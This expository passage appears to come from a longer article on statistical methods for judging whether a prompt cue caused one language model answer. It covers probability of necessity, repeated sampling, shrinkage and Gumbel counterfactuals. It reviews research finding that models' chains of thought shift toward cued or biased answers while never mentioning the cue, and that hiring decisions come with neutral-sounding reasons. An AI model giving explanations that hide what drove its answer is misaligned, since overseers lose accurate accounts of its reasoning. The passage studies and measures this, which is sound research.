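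It isn't clear that the inserted sentences caused the 66 opposite flips. Saxena and Upadhyay also cut and restarted the reasoning without inserting anything. For Qwen3-4B on StrategyQA, this alone raised tool use from 73.7% to 75.3%. At least 16 actions must have changed, and possibly many more, since changes in opposite directions cancel in these percentages. The 66 opposite flips come from two inserted sentences, or about 33 for each. The study gives no flip count for the restart, so we don't know whether 33 is more than a restart alone would produce.

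Adding text may also have an effect regardless of its content. A sentence meant to be neutral, "This is the answer I arrived at", lowered the use of the tool by 31.4 points for Qwen3-32B on StrategyQA, more than the confident sentence did. So the study neither shows nor rules out that models react against the inserted sentences more often than noise would explain. Counts of flips in each direction for the restart and the neutral sentence would help considerably to settle the question.

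Medicine has another check that needs no flips. Suppose a drug never kills anyone who would have survived without it. Then survival among patients who choose for themselves can't be higher than it would be if they all took the drug. In another invented example from Mueller and Pearl, 49% of men survive when a trial assigns them the drug, but 70% survive when men choose for themselves. The drug must therefore harm some men. The calculated share harmed is 21% for men and zero for women, although their trial results are practically the same. An equivalent check for cues would need records of people choosing whether to add the cue to the same questions.

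### Doubled risk in epidemiology and the courts

Courts faced this problem long before anyone put cues into prompts. A study shows that a drug or chemical raises the rate of a disease, and one person with the disease sues. Civil courts generally ask whether causation is "more likely than not", meaning a probability above 50%. Epidemiologists report the relative risk, the rate among exposed people divided by the rate among the unexposed. In the notation used here, it is p₁/p₀, and the lower bound on PN becomes

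1 − 1/(relative risk).

A relative risk above 2 thus puts PN above 0.5. In *Cook v. United States* (1982), quoted in *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, a federal court applied this reasoning to people who developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after a swine flu vaccination. The court held that if vaccination more than doubled the risk, a given case was more likely than not attributable to it. The court limited this to cases with the same interval since vaccination, a form of stratification. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2004 case in which a California court required a doubled risk as proof that breast implants had caused a plaintiff's cancer. Compensation decisions use the same formula. *The work-relatedness at a case of acute lymphoblastic leukemia* assesses the case of one radiation oncologist and takes a result above 50% to indicate that radiation was a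 cause.

The rule is sound as a sufficient condition for the average member of the group, provided that exposed and unexposed people are otherwise comparable. Tian and Pearl call it conservative because the true PN may be higher than the bound. It is therefore a mistake to reject every claim with a relative risk below 2. *Epidemiological evidence in proof of specific causation*, following the epidemiologist Sander Greenland, argues that proof doesn't require a doubled risk except under restrictive biological assumptions. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking and lung cancer, similarly concludes that when the relative risk is below 2, epidemiological evidence alone doesn't show whether causation is more likely than not. Likewise, a cue that raises matching answers from 10% to 15% has a relative risk of 1.5, and PN may be anything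 from 0.33 to 1.

Greenland and James Robins also raised a more basic objection. As Tian and Pearl summarize their 1989 paper, the probability of causation depends on how the cause and the effect are connected, even when nothing else distorts the comparison, and frequencies alone do not reveal this connection. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* illustrates one form of the problem with two exposed people and their unexposed twins. One exposed person dies during the study, and that person's twin dies later in the study. The other exposed person and twin both survive. One of two people dies in each group, so the relative risk is 1 and the formula gives 0, even though the exposure hastened the only death in the exposed group.

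For cues, the strength of this objection depends on which outcome we consider. PN as defined here concerns the final answer. Suppose a model would have chosen D anyway, but the cue makes it settle on D in its first sentence and argue for it from there. The cue was not necessary for the answer, but it still shaped the explanation, and we can't detect that effect by counting final answers.

The comment on the South Korean decision also requires that the plaintiff be typical of the group that the study covers. Legal writers, including Goldberg (2014), distinguish a statistical chance from a personal one. Strong evidence of an effect does not establish the personal chance. Barnes (2001), in *Too Many Probabilities*, contrasts the legal standard with the 5% significance level usual in science. The two percentages measure different things. In the example, the cue's overall effect is significant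 far beyond the 5% level, but PN may be no higher than 0.5.

The relative risk over all 1,000 questions is exactly 2, the legal threshold. If it were slightly higher, a reader who followed the rule would attribute all 120 cued answers to the cue and, under monotonicity, be wrong about nearly half of them. If the same reader had the probabilities for each question, they would attribute to the cue only the 70 cued answers on the responsive questions and be wrong about ten of them, without knowing which ten.

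## Estimating the cue's effect on one question by repeated sampling

Doctors can sometimes test a treatment on a single patient with an N-of-1 trial, in which they switch the patient between the treatment and a placebo in random order. The condition has to be long-term and the treatment's effects reversible. *Combined N-of-1 trials to investigate mexiletine in non-dystrophic myotonia* considers these trials hardly applicable to surgery or acute illness. They usually run for four to six periods, according to *From concepts, theory, and evidence of heterogeneity of treatment effects*. *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials* (Araujo, Julious and Senn, 2016) describes one for ulcerative colitis in which each of seven patients had two fortnights of nicotine gum and two of placebo. The researchers measured only the later part of each fortnight, to give the previous treatment time to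 wear off.

Cue experiments avoid these limits. If the experimenter opens a new conversation each time, every run starts from the same model and the same prompt, and nothing carries over from earlier runs. Twenty or even several hundred repetitions per condition are practical, as long as the provider doesn't update the model partway through.

### A worked example

The experimenter fixes the question, the order of the options and the sampling settings, then runs the prompt equally often with and without the cue and counts the cued answers. Suppose the model gives the cued answer in 3 of 20 runs without the cue and in 11 of 20 with it. Then

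effect = 0.55 − 0.15 = 0.40

standard error = √(0.55 × 0.45/20 + 0.15 × 0.85/20) = 0.137

95% interval = 0.40 ± 1.96 × 0.137, or 0.13 to 0.67.

The interval excludes zero, so the cue very probably affects this question, but the effect could be modest or very large. (An interval built from the two Wilson intervals runs from 0.10 to 0.62.) If 100 runs per condition gave the same shares, the interval would be narrower, from 0.28 to 0.52.

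The estimated lower bound on the probability of necessity is 0.40/0.55, or 0.73. If the observed shares were the true ones, at least 8 of the 11 cued answers would be due to the cue. However, the bound is a ratio of two uncertain numbers, and its approximate 95% interval runs from 0.17 to 0.91. Twenty runs per condition are enough here to show that the cue affects the model's answer, but not that most of the cued answers depend on it.

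The same calculation works when the experimenter changes a detail of the question instead of adding a cue. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was more qualified to be a nurse. The model chose the second candidate, a 26-year-old woman, in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and left everything else alone, it chose the second candidate, now a man, 30% of the time. The swap lowered the rate by 44 points, so at least 59% of the choices of the woman (0.44/0.74) depended on the candidates' genders. The explanations often cited age and personal traits but never gender.

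### Pulling small-sample estimates towards the average

When an experimenter estimates the effect on hundreds of questions, with 20 runs per condition for each, the largest estimates will usually be too large, as will the estimates for questions that pass a significance test. *Valuing Winners* (2026) describes the same problem in experiments that compare several treatments.

Shrinkage reduces this error by pulling each estimate towards the average over all questions. Araujo and colleagues explain the idea with two extremes. If a doctor has no trial data on a patient, the best prediction is the average effect in other patients. If the patient has completed an extremely long trial, the other patients hardly matter. Between these extremes, a weighted average of the two may do better than either. For a cue, it is

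adjusted effect = average effect + w × (observed effect − average effect)

w = B / (B + S²)

where B is again the variance of the true effects between questions and S is the standard error for this question. In the 1,000-question example, the average effect is 0.06 and B is 0.032. An observed effect of 0.40 from 20 runs per condition has S² = 0.019, so w is 0.63 and the adjusted effect is 0.27. With 100 runs per condition, w is 0.90 and the adjusted effect is 0.36.

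But the effect in the example is 0.60 on the responsive questions and zero on all the others, so no question has an effect near 0.27. Someone who knew this would calculate that counts of 3 and 11 out of 20 are about 31 times as likely on a responsive question as on a guessing one. There are twice as many guessing questions as responsive ones, so the odds are about 15 to 1 that this question is responsive. The best estimate of its effect is then 0.56, higher than the observed 0.40.

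The formula works well when the true effects cluster around their average, and badly when a cue does nothing on most questions and a great deal on a few. *Valuing Winners* similarly warns that shrinkage can underestimate the effect of a treatment that really is far better than the rest. Still, in simulations based on real online experiments, *Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments* (2019) found that shrinkage made the estimates more accurate for the large majority of treatments, even when an experiment compared only a few. An experimenter testing a cue should first plot the estimates for all questions. If they form two groups, a model with two groups is more suitable than one with a single average.

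Matton and colleagues use a more flexible kind of pooling. They collected 50 responses to each version of a question and judged that smaller samples would give very noisy estimates if each question were analyzed separately. Their statistical model assumes that related details, such as a candidate's gender in different questions, have effects of similar size, but it lets the direction of the effect vary. This approach would also suit a cue that makes the cued answer more likely on some questions and less likely on others.

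Even so, their results for single questions are imprecise. They score faithfulness as the correlation between how much each detail affects the answer and how often the explanations present it as an influence. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asks who is generally incompetent. GPT-4o scored −0.34 on it, with a 90% interval from −0.92 to 0.28. Much of that width probably comes from having only three details to correlate.

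### Selecting questions by a ten-point effect

Macar and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, 100 times per condition to find their 40 questions on which a professor's opinion raised the share of cued answers by more than ten percentage points. The professor always favored a wrong option.

A question can pass this test by chance. If the model picks the cued option 30% of the time in both conditions, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7/100), or 6.5 points, so ten points is only about one and a half standard errors. The risk depends heavily on how often the model picks the option without the cue:

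| Cued answers without the cue | Standard error of the difference | Chance of passing if the cue has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.1 points | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 4.2 points | about 1% |
| 30% | 6.5 points | about 6% |
| 50% | 7.1 points | about 8% |

Macar and colleagues don't state how many questions they screened or how often the model picked the cued options without the cue, so the number of false positives among the 40 is unknown. If they screened 200 questions with a 30% baseline and the cue had no effect, about 12 would have passed. But questions the model usually answers correctly almost never pass by chance, because it rarely picks any particular wrong option.

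Like a significance test, the rule also exaggerates the effects on the questions it selects. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, note that this bias grows with sampling noise and the selection threshold, and shrinks as the true effect gets larger. Suppose a cue raises the share of cued answers by five points, from 30% to 35%. The question has about a 22% chance of passing the ten-point rule, and when it passes, the observed effect averages about 14 points.

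Even without sampling error, an effect of just over ten points can leave it quite uncertain whether the cue caused a particular response. If the cue raises the share from 30% to 41%, the question passes, but the lower bound on the probability of necessity is only 0.27. If the cue raises the share from 2% to 40%, the question also passes, and the bound is 0.95.

Picking a chain that doesn't mention the cue, as Macar and colleagues did for each question, can lower the chance that the chosen answer depends on the cue. In the first case, suppose that exactly 11 of the 41 cued answers depend on the cue, and that the chains for 8 of those 11 mention the professor while no other chains do. Then only 3 of the 33 chains that don't mention the professor have answers that depend on the cue. A researcher who picked one of these 33 at random would have a 91% chance of getting an answer that the model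 would have given without the cue.

### Moving an explanation into a prompt without the cue

Macar and colleagues then tested how each chosen chain affected the model without the cue. They removed the professor's opinion from the prompt, started the model's reasoning with the chain's first sentence, and let the model continue 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, then the first three, and so on to the end of the chain. A chain of 60 sentences takes 6,000 continuations.

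Neither the new prompt nor the transplanted sentences mention the professor, so any increase in cued answers must come from the content of those sentences. For example, if the model gives the cued answer 15% of the time with no transplanted sentences and 40% of the time after the first ten, those ten sentences raise the rate by 25 percentage points.

The share of cued answers generally rose as the transplanted portion grew, usually without a jump at any one sentence. Even without the cue, the model didn't immediately backtrack from the biased reasoning. Macar and colleagues describe the cue's influence as subtle, diffuse and cumulative. They found that the word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often in the cued runs, so the cue may make the model less likely to reconsider.

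The rise alone is weak evidence about the cue, because every chain in the test had ended in the cued answer. If the model reaches option D by luck in a run without the cue, transplanting more of that chain will also make the model answer D more often, and almost every time by the end. A question that passed Macar and colleagues' selection rule by chance would therefore still produce a rising curve. The shape of the rise could be more useful evidence if compared with the shape for uncued chains that ended in the same wrong answer, but they report no such comparison.

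Wrong answers can build up gradually without a cue. Du and colleagues resampled chains of thought on mathematics problems 50 times from each step and tracked the probability of the chain's final answer. With Qwen3-1.7B in reasoning mode, this probability rose gradually in 59% of wrong responses and suddenly in 24%, with a single step making up at least half of the rise. With reasoning mode off, sudden rises were slightly more common than gradual ones. The tasks are different and the model is much smaller, but reasoning models may typically arrive at wrong answers gradually, whether or not the prompt contains a cue.

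### Nudged or rationalised?

Macar and colleagues propose describing these chains as "nudged reasoning". A model writing a chain of thought makes many small choices, such as which fact to recall, how to present it and whether to go back and check a step. On their account, the cue slightly shifts each choice, and these shifts can add up to a large one. If each of 20 sentences multiplies the odds of the cued answer by 1.1, the first sentence raises that answer's probability from 10% to only 10.9%, but all 20 raise it to 43%.

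Macar and colleagues see the process as genuine reasoning that the cue biases toward the cued answer. The usual alternative is that the model settles on that answer first and then makes up reasons for it. If Macar and colleagues are right, it may be impossible to point to one false statement in the chain of thought that hides the cue, because the whole chain leans slightly toward the cued answer.

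Examples of altered reasoning fit either account. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* compares chains written with and without a cue, and finds differences even when the cued chain never mentions the cue. Some cued chains contain factual errors. One reinterprets an "electrical path" as a physical path that must stay clear of obstructions, and another omits glaciers and grasslands, which the uncued chain had discussed. These distortions are more obvious than a shift in emphasis, but some could also arise between two uncued runs.

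The transplant results don't show which account is correct either. Even if the model's answer was already fixed as D, it could write a persuasive case for D, and the same model, given more and more of that case in a prompt without the cue, would become more likely to answer D. To find out whether the answer was fixed early, the experimenter has to leave the cue in the prompt and resample from different points in the chain. If the cued answer is almost certain from the first sentence, the rest of the reasoning did little to produce it.

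Du and colleagues resampled in this way, calling a step consequential if it changes the probability of the final answer by more than ten percentage points. In their cue test, 15% of responses contained a consequential step when the prompt included the cue, compared with 58% when it didn't. This supports the view that the cue largely settles the answer in advance. But their cue was so strong that 95% of answers matched it, which left little room for the reasoning to raise that share. The reasoning could also have nudged the answer through many steps worth a point or two each, none of which would count as consequential. The question is still open, and weaker cues would test the nudging account more fairly.

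Macar and colleagues also argue that cues usually fail to change the answer (more than 80% of the time in Chua and Evans's data), which they take as a sign that the model is still reasoning. This argument is weaker because an average failure rate of 80% could come from a cue that always changes the answer on a fifth of the questions and never on the rest, and Macar and colleagues selected their 40 questions because the cue had an effect on them.

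### A candidate's name as the influence

Macar and colleagues also used repeated sampling to study a more realistic case, the influence of a job candidate's name on a hiring decision. They took the prompts from *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025), in which models received identical résumés under names suggesting different ethnicities and genders. When the prompts included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture, interview rates differed by up to 12%. The differences consistently favored Black candidates over White ones and women over men, while the models gave neutral-sounding reasons for their decisions.

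Macar and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview each candidate for a mid-level IT job. They ran every prompt 100 times and kept eight on which the decision varied, with an average "yes" rate of 46.3%. For each résumé and name, they then generated 500 chains of thought and resampled the rest of each chain once from every sentence. One continuation gives very little evidence about a single sentence's effect, so they grouped similar sentences from different chains and calculated how much the "yes" rate changed, on average, after a sentence from each group.

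Sentences like "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" were among the most favorable, raising the rate by 7.5 points for one résumé. Mentioning that a candidate was bilingual lowered it by 5.9 points for another. "So maybe he's too senior" lowered the rate for one résumé, but "So maybe he's overqualified" slightly raised it for four others. Someone reading a single rejection that calls the candidate overqualified therefore can't assume that overqualification was the reason.

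The model also tended to write sentences that helped a candidate more often when the name suggested a Black woman than when it suggested a White man. The correlation between a sentence's effect and this difference in frequency was 0.25, which is statistically significant but accounts for only about 6% of the variation. In a separate regression, the sentences accounted for an estimated 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision on average, although the result was significant for only five of the eight résumés.

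That percentage needs some caution because the regression only records which sentences appear in a chain, without resampling. Macar and colleagues point out that "Therefore, the answer is no" goes with a rejection 99% of the time but has almost no causal effect, because the model has already decided earlier in the chain. Other sentences in the regression could also reflect a decision already made. The resampled effects are better evidence of what the sentences do, but they are averages over many chains.

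### What more runs can't settle

Repeated sampling can detect a cue's effect only when the answers vary. If a model rejects a candidate in every run under every name, the experiment finds no effect, even if some names brought the candidate much closer to being accepted. The results for the eight résumés therefore apply to borderline decisions. Greedy decoding on a deterministic system has the same limitation.

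Repeated sampling also requires a known influence that the experimenter can remove. Karvonen and Marks found that deleting names doesn't always make a résumé neutral, because models can infer a candidate's ethnicity from membership of a college's alumni group. An experimenter who varied only the names would miss that influence. The computation also adds up quickly. Macar and colleagues consider this the main limitation of resampling, and think that the method currently suits later analysis better than real-time monitoring.

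In the worked example, unlimited runs would establish the two probabilities exactly. If they were 15% and 55%, the probability of necessity for this question would lie between 0.73 and 1. A person shown one of the 11 cued responses could then reasonably say that the cue probably caused its answer. But up to three of the 11 might have given the same answer without the cue, and more runs would not identify them. Transplanting all 11 explanations wouldn't identify them either, because an explanation that reached the cued answer by luck would also lead the model to that answer without the cue.

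## Asking what one response would have been without the cue

A rerun without the cue can't show what a particular response would have been, because it changes both the prompt and the random numbers that the software draws to choose each token. If the model answers D with the cue and A in the rerun, the new random numbers could have caused the change.

Isolating the cue's effect would require removing the cue while keeping the original random numbers. But removing the cue changes the token probabilities, so we need an assumption about which token each random number selects under the new probabilities. This assumption is called a coupling.

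### Three couplings for one question

Suppose a cue raises the model's rate of answering D from 30% to 60%, and a single random number between 0 and 1 decides each run. With the cue, the model answers D if the number is below 0.6. At least three rules for the same run without the cue fit the measured 30%:

- **Shared threshold:** the model answers D if the same number is below 0.3.
- **Independent draws:** a new number decides, and the model answers D if it is below 0.3.
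- **Opposed draws:** the model answers D if the same number is above 0.7.

Over 100 runs, the expected results are:

| Coupling | D either way | D only with the cue | D only without the cue | Never D | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared threshold | 30 | 30 | 0 | 40 | 0.5 |
| Independent draws | 18 | 42 | 12 | 28 | 0.7 |
| Opposed draws | 0 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 1.0 |

In every row, the model answers D in 60 runs with the cue and in 30 without it. The probability of necessity is the number of runs in the "only with the cue" column divided by 60. The shared threshold satisfies monotonicity and gives the lower bound derived earlier. The opposed draws give the upper bound, and mixing the two rules can give any value in between.

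A million runs per condition would measure the 60% and the 30% very precisely, but the results would still fit all three rows. The rows differ only in how outcomes with the cue pair up with outcomes without it, and nobody can observe that pairing. Any other frequency within one condition, such as how often the cued explanations mention the professor, also fails to reveal it.

### Sampling by adding noise to the scores

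Two groups working independently proposed the same way to choose a coupling for language models: Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, and Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*. Both use the Gumbel-max trick, which replaces the usual random draw of a token with three steps:

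1. The model gives every possible next token a score, as usual.
2. The software draws a separate random number for each token from the Gumbel distribution, by taking a number u between 0 and 1 and computing −ln(−ln u). Nine in ten of these numbers lie between −1.1 and 3.0.
3. The software adds each token's random number to its score and picks the token with the highest total.

A token's chance of being chosen is e^score divided by the sum of e^score over all tokens, as in ordinary sampling, so the method doesn't change how often each token is chosen. But all the randomness comes from the added noise, which the experimenter can reuse when the scores change.

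Suppose the model answers the question above with a single letter, and only ever chooses A or D. The logarithms of the probabilities can serve as scores. One possible draw of the noise gives:

| Option | Noise | Total with the cue | Total without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.90 | −0.51 + 0.90 = 0.39 | −1.20 + 0.90 = −0.30 |
| A | 0.20 | −0.92 + 0.20 = −0.72 | −0.36 + 0.20 = −0.16 |

With this noise, the model answers D with the cue and A without it, so the cue made the difference. If the noise for D had been 1.50, D would have won both times. D wins with the cue if its noise minus A's is above −0.41, and without the cue if that difference is above 0.85. Both cases use the same noise difference, so the probability of necessity is 0.5. The method in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues, 2021) satisfies monotonicity whenever there are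 only two options.

Sharing the noise helps even when estimating only the average effect of a cue. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models this way in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, and needed up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions as with independent runs. In the example, sharing the noise lowers the variance of the difference between one cued and one uncued answer from 0.45 to 0.21, so fewer than half as many runs give the same precision.

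The paired answers from such an experiment are easy to misread because they depend on how the experimenter set up the random numbers. With shared noise, the experimenter would never see D appear only without the cue, and might conclude that the cue never deters the model. With independent noise, the same model and cue would produce 12 such pairs in every 100.

### Recovering and replaying the noise

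Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random-number generator at each token so that they can regenerate the same noise after changing the prompt or a word of the response. This takes far less memory than saving the noise for the whole vocabulary. In a cue experiment that regenerates the whole response, starting the generator from the same seed is enough to give each token position the same noise. It isn't enough if the model continues from the middle of a response, because a later token would then get the noise originally used for the first one.

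If nobody saved the noise, Ravfogel and colleagues recover noise that could have produced the text. For each token of the observed text, they:

1. Give the model the original prompt and the text up to that token, and record the scores of all possible next tokens.
2. Draw a winning total for the observed token from the distribution that the highest total follows. This is a Gumbel distribution shifted by the logarithm of the sum of e^score over all tokens.
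3. Draw a total for every other token from its own shifted Gumbel distribution, cut off so that it can't exceed the winning total.
4. Subtract the scores from the totals, which leaves the noise.

Researchers replay the noise by adding it to the new scores at each position and picking the token with the highest total. The model then scores the next token based on the new text so far. If the new text is longer than the old text, the researchers draw fresh noise for the extra tokens.

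Many sets of noise could have produced the same text, and this procedure draws one of them at random. Suppose a response answered D with the cue. Without the cue, about half of the recovered sets would give D again and half would give A. Repeating the recovery therefore gives the same probability of 0.5 as the shared threshold, and doesn't reveal whether this response depended on the cue. Saved noise gives a single answer, but that answer still depends on using the Gumbel method to apply the noise to the new scores.

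### What happened when researchers replayed noise

Ravfogel and colleagues changed the model and kept the prompt the same. They generated 500 continuations of up to 25 tokens from the first five words of Wikipedia sentences, recovered the noise, and replayed it in altered versions of the models. Ideally, an alteration meant to change one fact or behaviour would not change these unrelated sentences. The most precise technique, which edited single facts in GPT2-XL, still produced sentences that differed from the originals by an edit distance of 10% to 15%. Training LLaMA3-8b to follow instructions changed one biography's subject from a weightlifter to a squash player.

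They also tested an edit that moved the Louvre from Paris to Rome. They kept 75 sentences from the original model that mentioned both the Louvre and Paris. After the edit, 54.6% of the replayed sentences put the museum in Rome and 45.4% still put it in Paris. Other details often changed too.

Chatzi and colleagues changed words in the model's output. Llama 3 8B-Instruct wrote a story about a Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island and loses everything. They renamed her Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. With fresh sampling noise, the new story departed from the original after a few tokens. With the original noise, it matched the original for longer before the plot changed, and Maeve wished for her lost love and got him back.

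In a larger test, they replaced one token in the answers to 2,000 user questions, once in the first half of each answer and once in the second. For both models, the text after the replacement was closer to the original with replayed noise than with fresh noise. This confirms that replaying noise preserves more of a text, but not that the preserved text is what the model would have written, since a different coupling could preserve more or less.

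They then applied the method to individual cases, which is closer to judging a single explanation. They had Llama 3 invent census records, changed the sex in each record, and regenerated the later entries with the same sampling noise. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when they became women, and most women's stayed the same or rose when they became men, although the original median incomes of the two groups were equal. The choice of coupling affects which of the fictional people gain or lose income, but not the average change.

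### Stability as a reason for choosing Gumbel noise

Both groups justify the Gumbel method mainly by a property called counterfactual stability, which Michael Oberst and David Sontag introduced in 2019. Under this property, an outcome can change from one option to another only if the other option has become more likely relative to the first. Chatzi and colleagues give an example with two tokens, A at 60% and B at 40%. Suppose the software picks A, and a change to the prompt then raises A to 70%. The software must still pick A, because B has become less likely relative to A.

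This rules out some couplings that otherwise look reasonable. Another common way to sample lays the options end to end on a scale from 0 to 1, giving each a length equal to its probability, and picks the option where a random number falls. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that the counterfactuals this produces depend on the arbitrary order of the options. The effect can be large, as in this example:

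| Option | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
| D (cued) | 30% | 60% |
| A | 60% | 10% |
| B | 10% | 30% |

In the order D, A, B, option D covers the range from 0 to 0.3 without the cue and from 0 to 0.6 with it. The ranges overlap by 0.3, so the probability of necessity is 1 − 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. In the order A, D, B, option D covers 0.6 to 0.9 without the cue and 0.1 to 0.7 with it. The overlap falls to 0.1, and the probability of necessity rises to about 0.83.

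The Gumbel method doesn't depend on the order. Lorberbom and colleagues derive the probability that it picks the same option i under two sets of probabilities p and q:

1 / (1 + the sum, over every other option j, of the larger of pⱼ/pᵢ and qⱼ/qᵢ).

For D, this is 1/(1 + 2 + 0.5), or 0.286, so the probability of necessity is 1 − 0.286/0.6, or 0.52, slightly above the lower bound of 0.5. In about 1.4% of runs, the model would answer D without the cue but B with it. Stability allows this because the cue doubles the probability of D but triples that of B. So stability doesn't guarantee monotonicity when there are three or more options.

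Other methods also satisfy stability and give different counterfactuals. Ravfogel and colleagues narrow the choice by assuming, as in a classic model of human decisions, that each option's score receives independent noise from the same distribution and the option with the highest total is chosen. Under this assumption, only Gumbel noise reproduces the model's probabilities when there are more than two options. But sampling the model can't confirm the assumption. Lorberbom and colleagues instead treat the coupling as a design decision and train a method to suit a chosen goal, such as estimating average effects with the least variance.

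### Beckers's objection

In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) argues that the Gumbel approach misrepresents what a language model is. The approach treats a random process as a deterministic one with hidden noise, and it assumes that someone can replace the sampler without changing the model.

One reply is that real computers are deterministic. Their random numbers come from a formula and a starting value, so a definite answer might exist for the software that produced a response. Corvelo Benz and colleagues also note that the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used software library, implements the Gumbel-max method. Beckers accepts that a literal description of the computer would be deterministic, but considers it the wrong description for most purposes. If the software takes its starting value from the clock, what the model would have answered to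 another prompt depends on when it was run.

Beckers prefers to treat each token as truly random. There is then no hidden noise to keep, and the actual response carries no information about the response to a different prompt. On this view, the response that might have occurred without the cue follows the model's ordinary probabilities for the prompt without the cue. Anyone who can query the model can therefore get a valid sample of it by rerunning the model on that prompt. The probability of necessity for the 30%–60% question is then 0.7, as with independent draws.

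Beckers also shows that the Gumbel method assumes more than stability. In one of his examples, the model picks the second of three options, and a different prompt would give the options probabilities of 40%, 0% and 60%. Stability allows both the first option and the third, so it gives no reason to change these probabilities. The Gumbel method still changes them to 35%, 0% and 65%.

These are good reasons not to treat a Gumbel counterfactual as an established fact about the model. But Beckers's alternative gives strange results when used to assign responsibility to a cue. If the model ignores the cue and guesses among four options, a cued answer would have a probability of necessity of 0.75, because a new guess would differ three times out of four. A placebo insertion would get the same 0.75. That is the correct rate at which a new run would differ, but using it to assign responsibility attributes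 ordinary randomness to the cue.

Beckers offers a version that builds in stability by excluding the outcomes that violate it and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. This reduces the result for the guessing question to 0. On the 30%–60% question, however, every A response stays A when the cue is removed, while 30% of the D responses stay D. The model would then answer D in only 18% of runs without the cue (0.6 × 0.3), but its measured rate is 30%, so this version isn't a coupling of the two measured rates.

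### Stating the coupling as a convention

De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, proposes separating the coupling from everything an experiment can test. The analyst first estimates the probabilities under each condition, then specifies how outcomes pair up. De Lara regards the pairing as an arbitrary choice that no data could refute, so the second step involves no estimation.

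His invented drug trial shows how much the choice of assumption can matter for one person. The average health score is 7.8 at a dose of 4 and 9.7 at a dose of 6. Alice received the lower dose and scored 5. Two assumptions about her score at the higher dose fit the trial equally well. She would have scored about 6.9 if patients keep their rank when the dose changes, or about 12.6 if the ranks reverse.

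The statistician Philip Dawid called such untestable claims "metaphysical" in 2000 and recommended restricting causal analysis to the effects of interventions. De Lara keeps such claims because ideas such as harm and fairness to an individual depend on them, but wants analysts to state their assumptions. For the cue, analysts would report a probability of necessity of 0.5 under a shared threshold and 0.7 under independent draws, or give the whole range from 0.5 to 1, because each single number depends on an assumption.

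### Long explanations and closed models

Replaying noise is less informative for a chain of thought than in the single-letter example. Stability applies to one token at a time, with the earlier text unchanged. Once the two texts differ by a token, the model scores the next token in a different context, so further differences can follow. An extra word also shifts later positions, so the noise that helped select "temple" at position 40 may now apply where the sentence needs "mound".

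Ravfogel and colleagues observe that small differences accumulate quickly, even in continuations of at most 25 tokens. In a chain of thought with thousands of tokens, most of the replayed noise could be applied to text unrelated to the original. If the two texts diverge early and little else links their final answers, replaying the noise will be much like sampling a fresh run. The probability of necessity in the example would then be closer to 0.7 than to 0.5, even though the coupling rule for each token hasn't changed.

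Long responses generated with shared noise may still be somewhat connected. Corvelo Benz and colleagues found that shared noise reduced the number of samples needed on several benchmarks because the models tended to be right or wrong together, though their proofs cover only single-token answers. An experimenter could measure the connection for a particular cue by running many pairs with shared noise and checking whether their final answers match more often than those of independent pairs. This would show what the chosen coupling implies for long responses, but not that the coupling is correct.

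Replay also requires the model to produce the same scores each time, which batching on a server can prevent. One can check for this by replaying the noise on the original prompt and confirming that it reproduces the original response. Many systems sample only from the most likely tokens, and Chatzi and colleagues warn that the Gumbel method may then violate stability.

Outsiders can't do any of this with most commercial models, because they can't see the full token scores or the random draws. They could recover noise by using an open model as a stand-in, but the results would describe how the open model reacts to the cue.

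In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) used language models to rewrite student essays. They recovered the noise that would have produced each essay if a model had written it, then reused that noise with a prompt requesting a different score. The original Llama model was a poor stand-in for the student writers. It gave their writing a low probability, so the recovered noise mostly reflected this mismatch.

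Training the model on student writing made the replay preserve much more of the original text. On one set of essays, similarity to the original rose from 0.56 to 0.80, but agreement with the requested score fell from 0.17 to about zero. The rewrites stayed close to the originals and largely failed to reflect the changed instruction. Further training restored the agreement but reduced similarity. High similarity therefore doesn't show that a replay has captured the effect of changing the prompt. McNichols and colleagues call the Gumbel method "a modeling choice rather than a discovered structure".

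### When the choice hardly matters

All three couplings give nearly the same result if the model almost never chooses the cued answer without the cue:

| Cued answer, without and with the cue | Shared threshold | Independent draws | Opposed draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% and 25% | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 30% and 60% | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 10% and 70% | 0.86 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 2% and 60% | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1 |

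If the two rates add up to at most 100%, the gap between the lowest and highest values is the rate without the cue divided by the rate with it. In the last row, at most 2 of every 60 cued answers could have occurred without the cue, however the runs pair up. Experimenters who want to make claims about single answers should therefore point the cue at an option that the model rarely picks without it.

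Showing that an answer is this rare takes a fair number of runs. If the cued option never appears in 100 runs without the cue, the 95% Wilson interval for its rate still extends to 3.7%. If its rate with the cue is 60%, the probability of necessity would be at least 0.94 under any coupling, ignoring the uncertainty in the 60%.

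## Deciding whether an explanation hides the cue's influence

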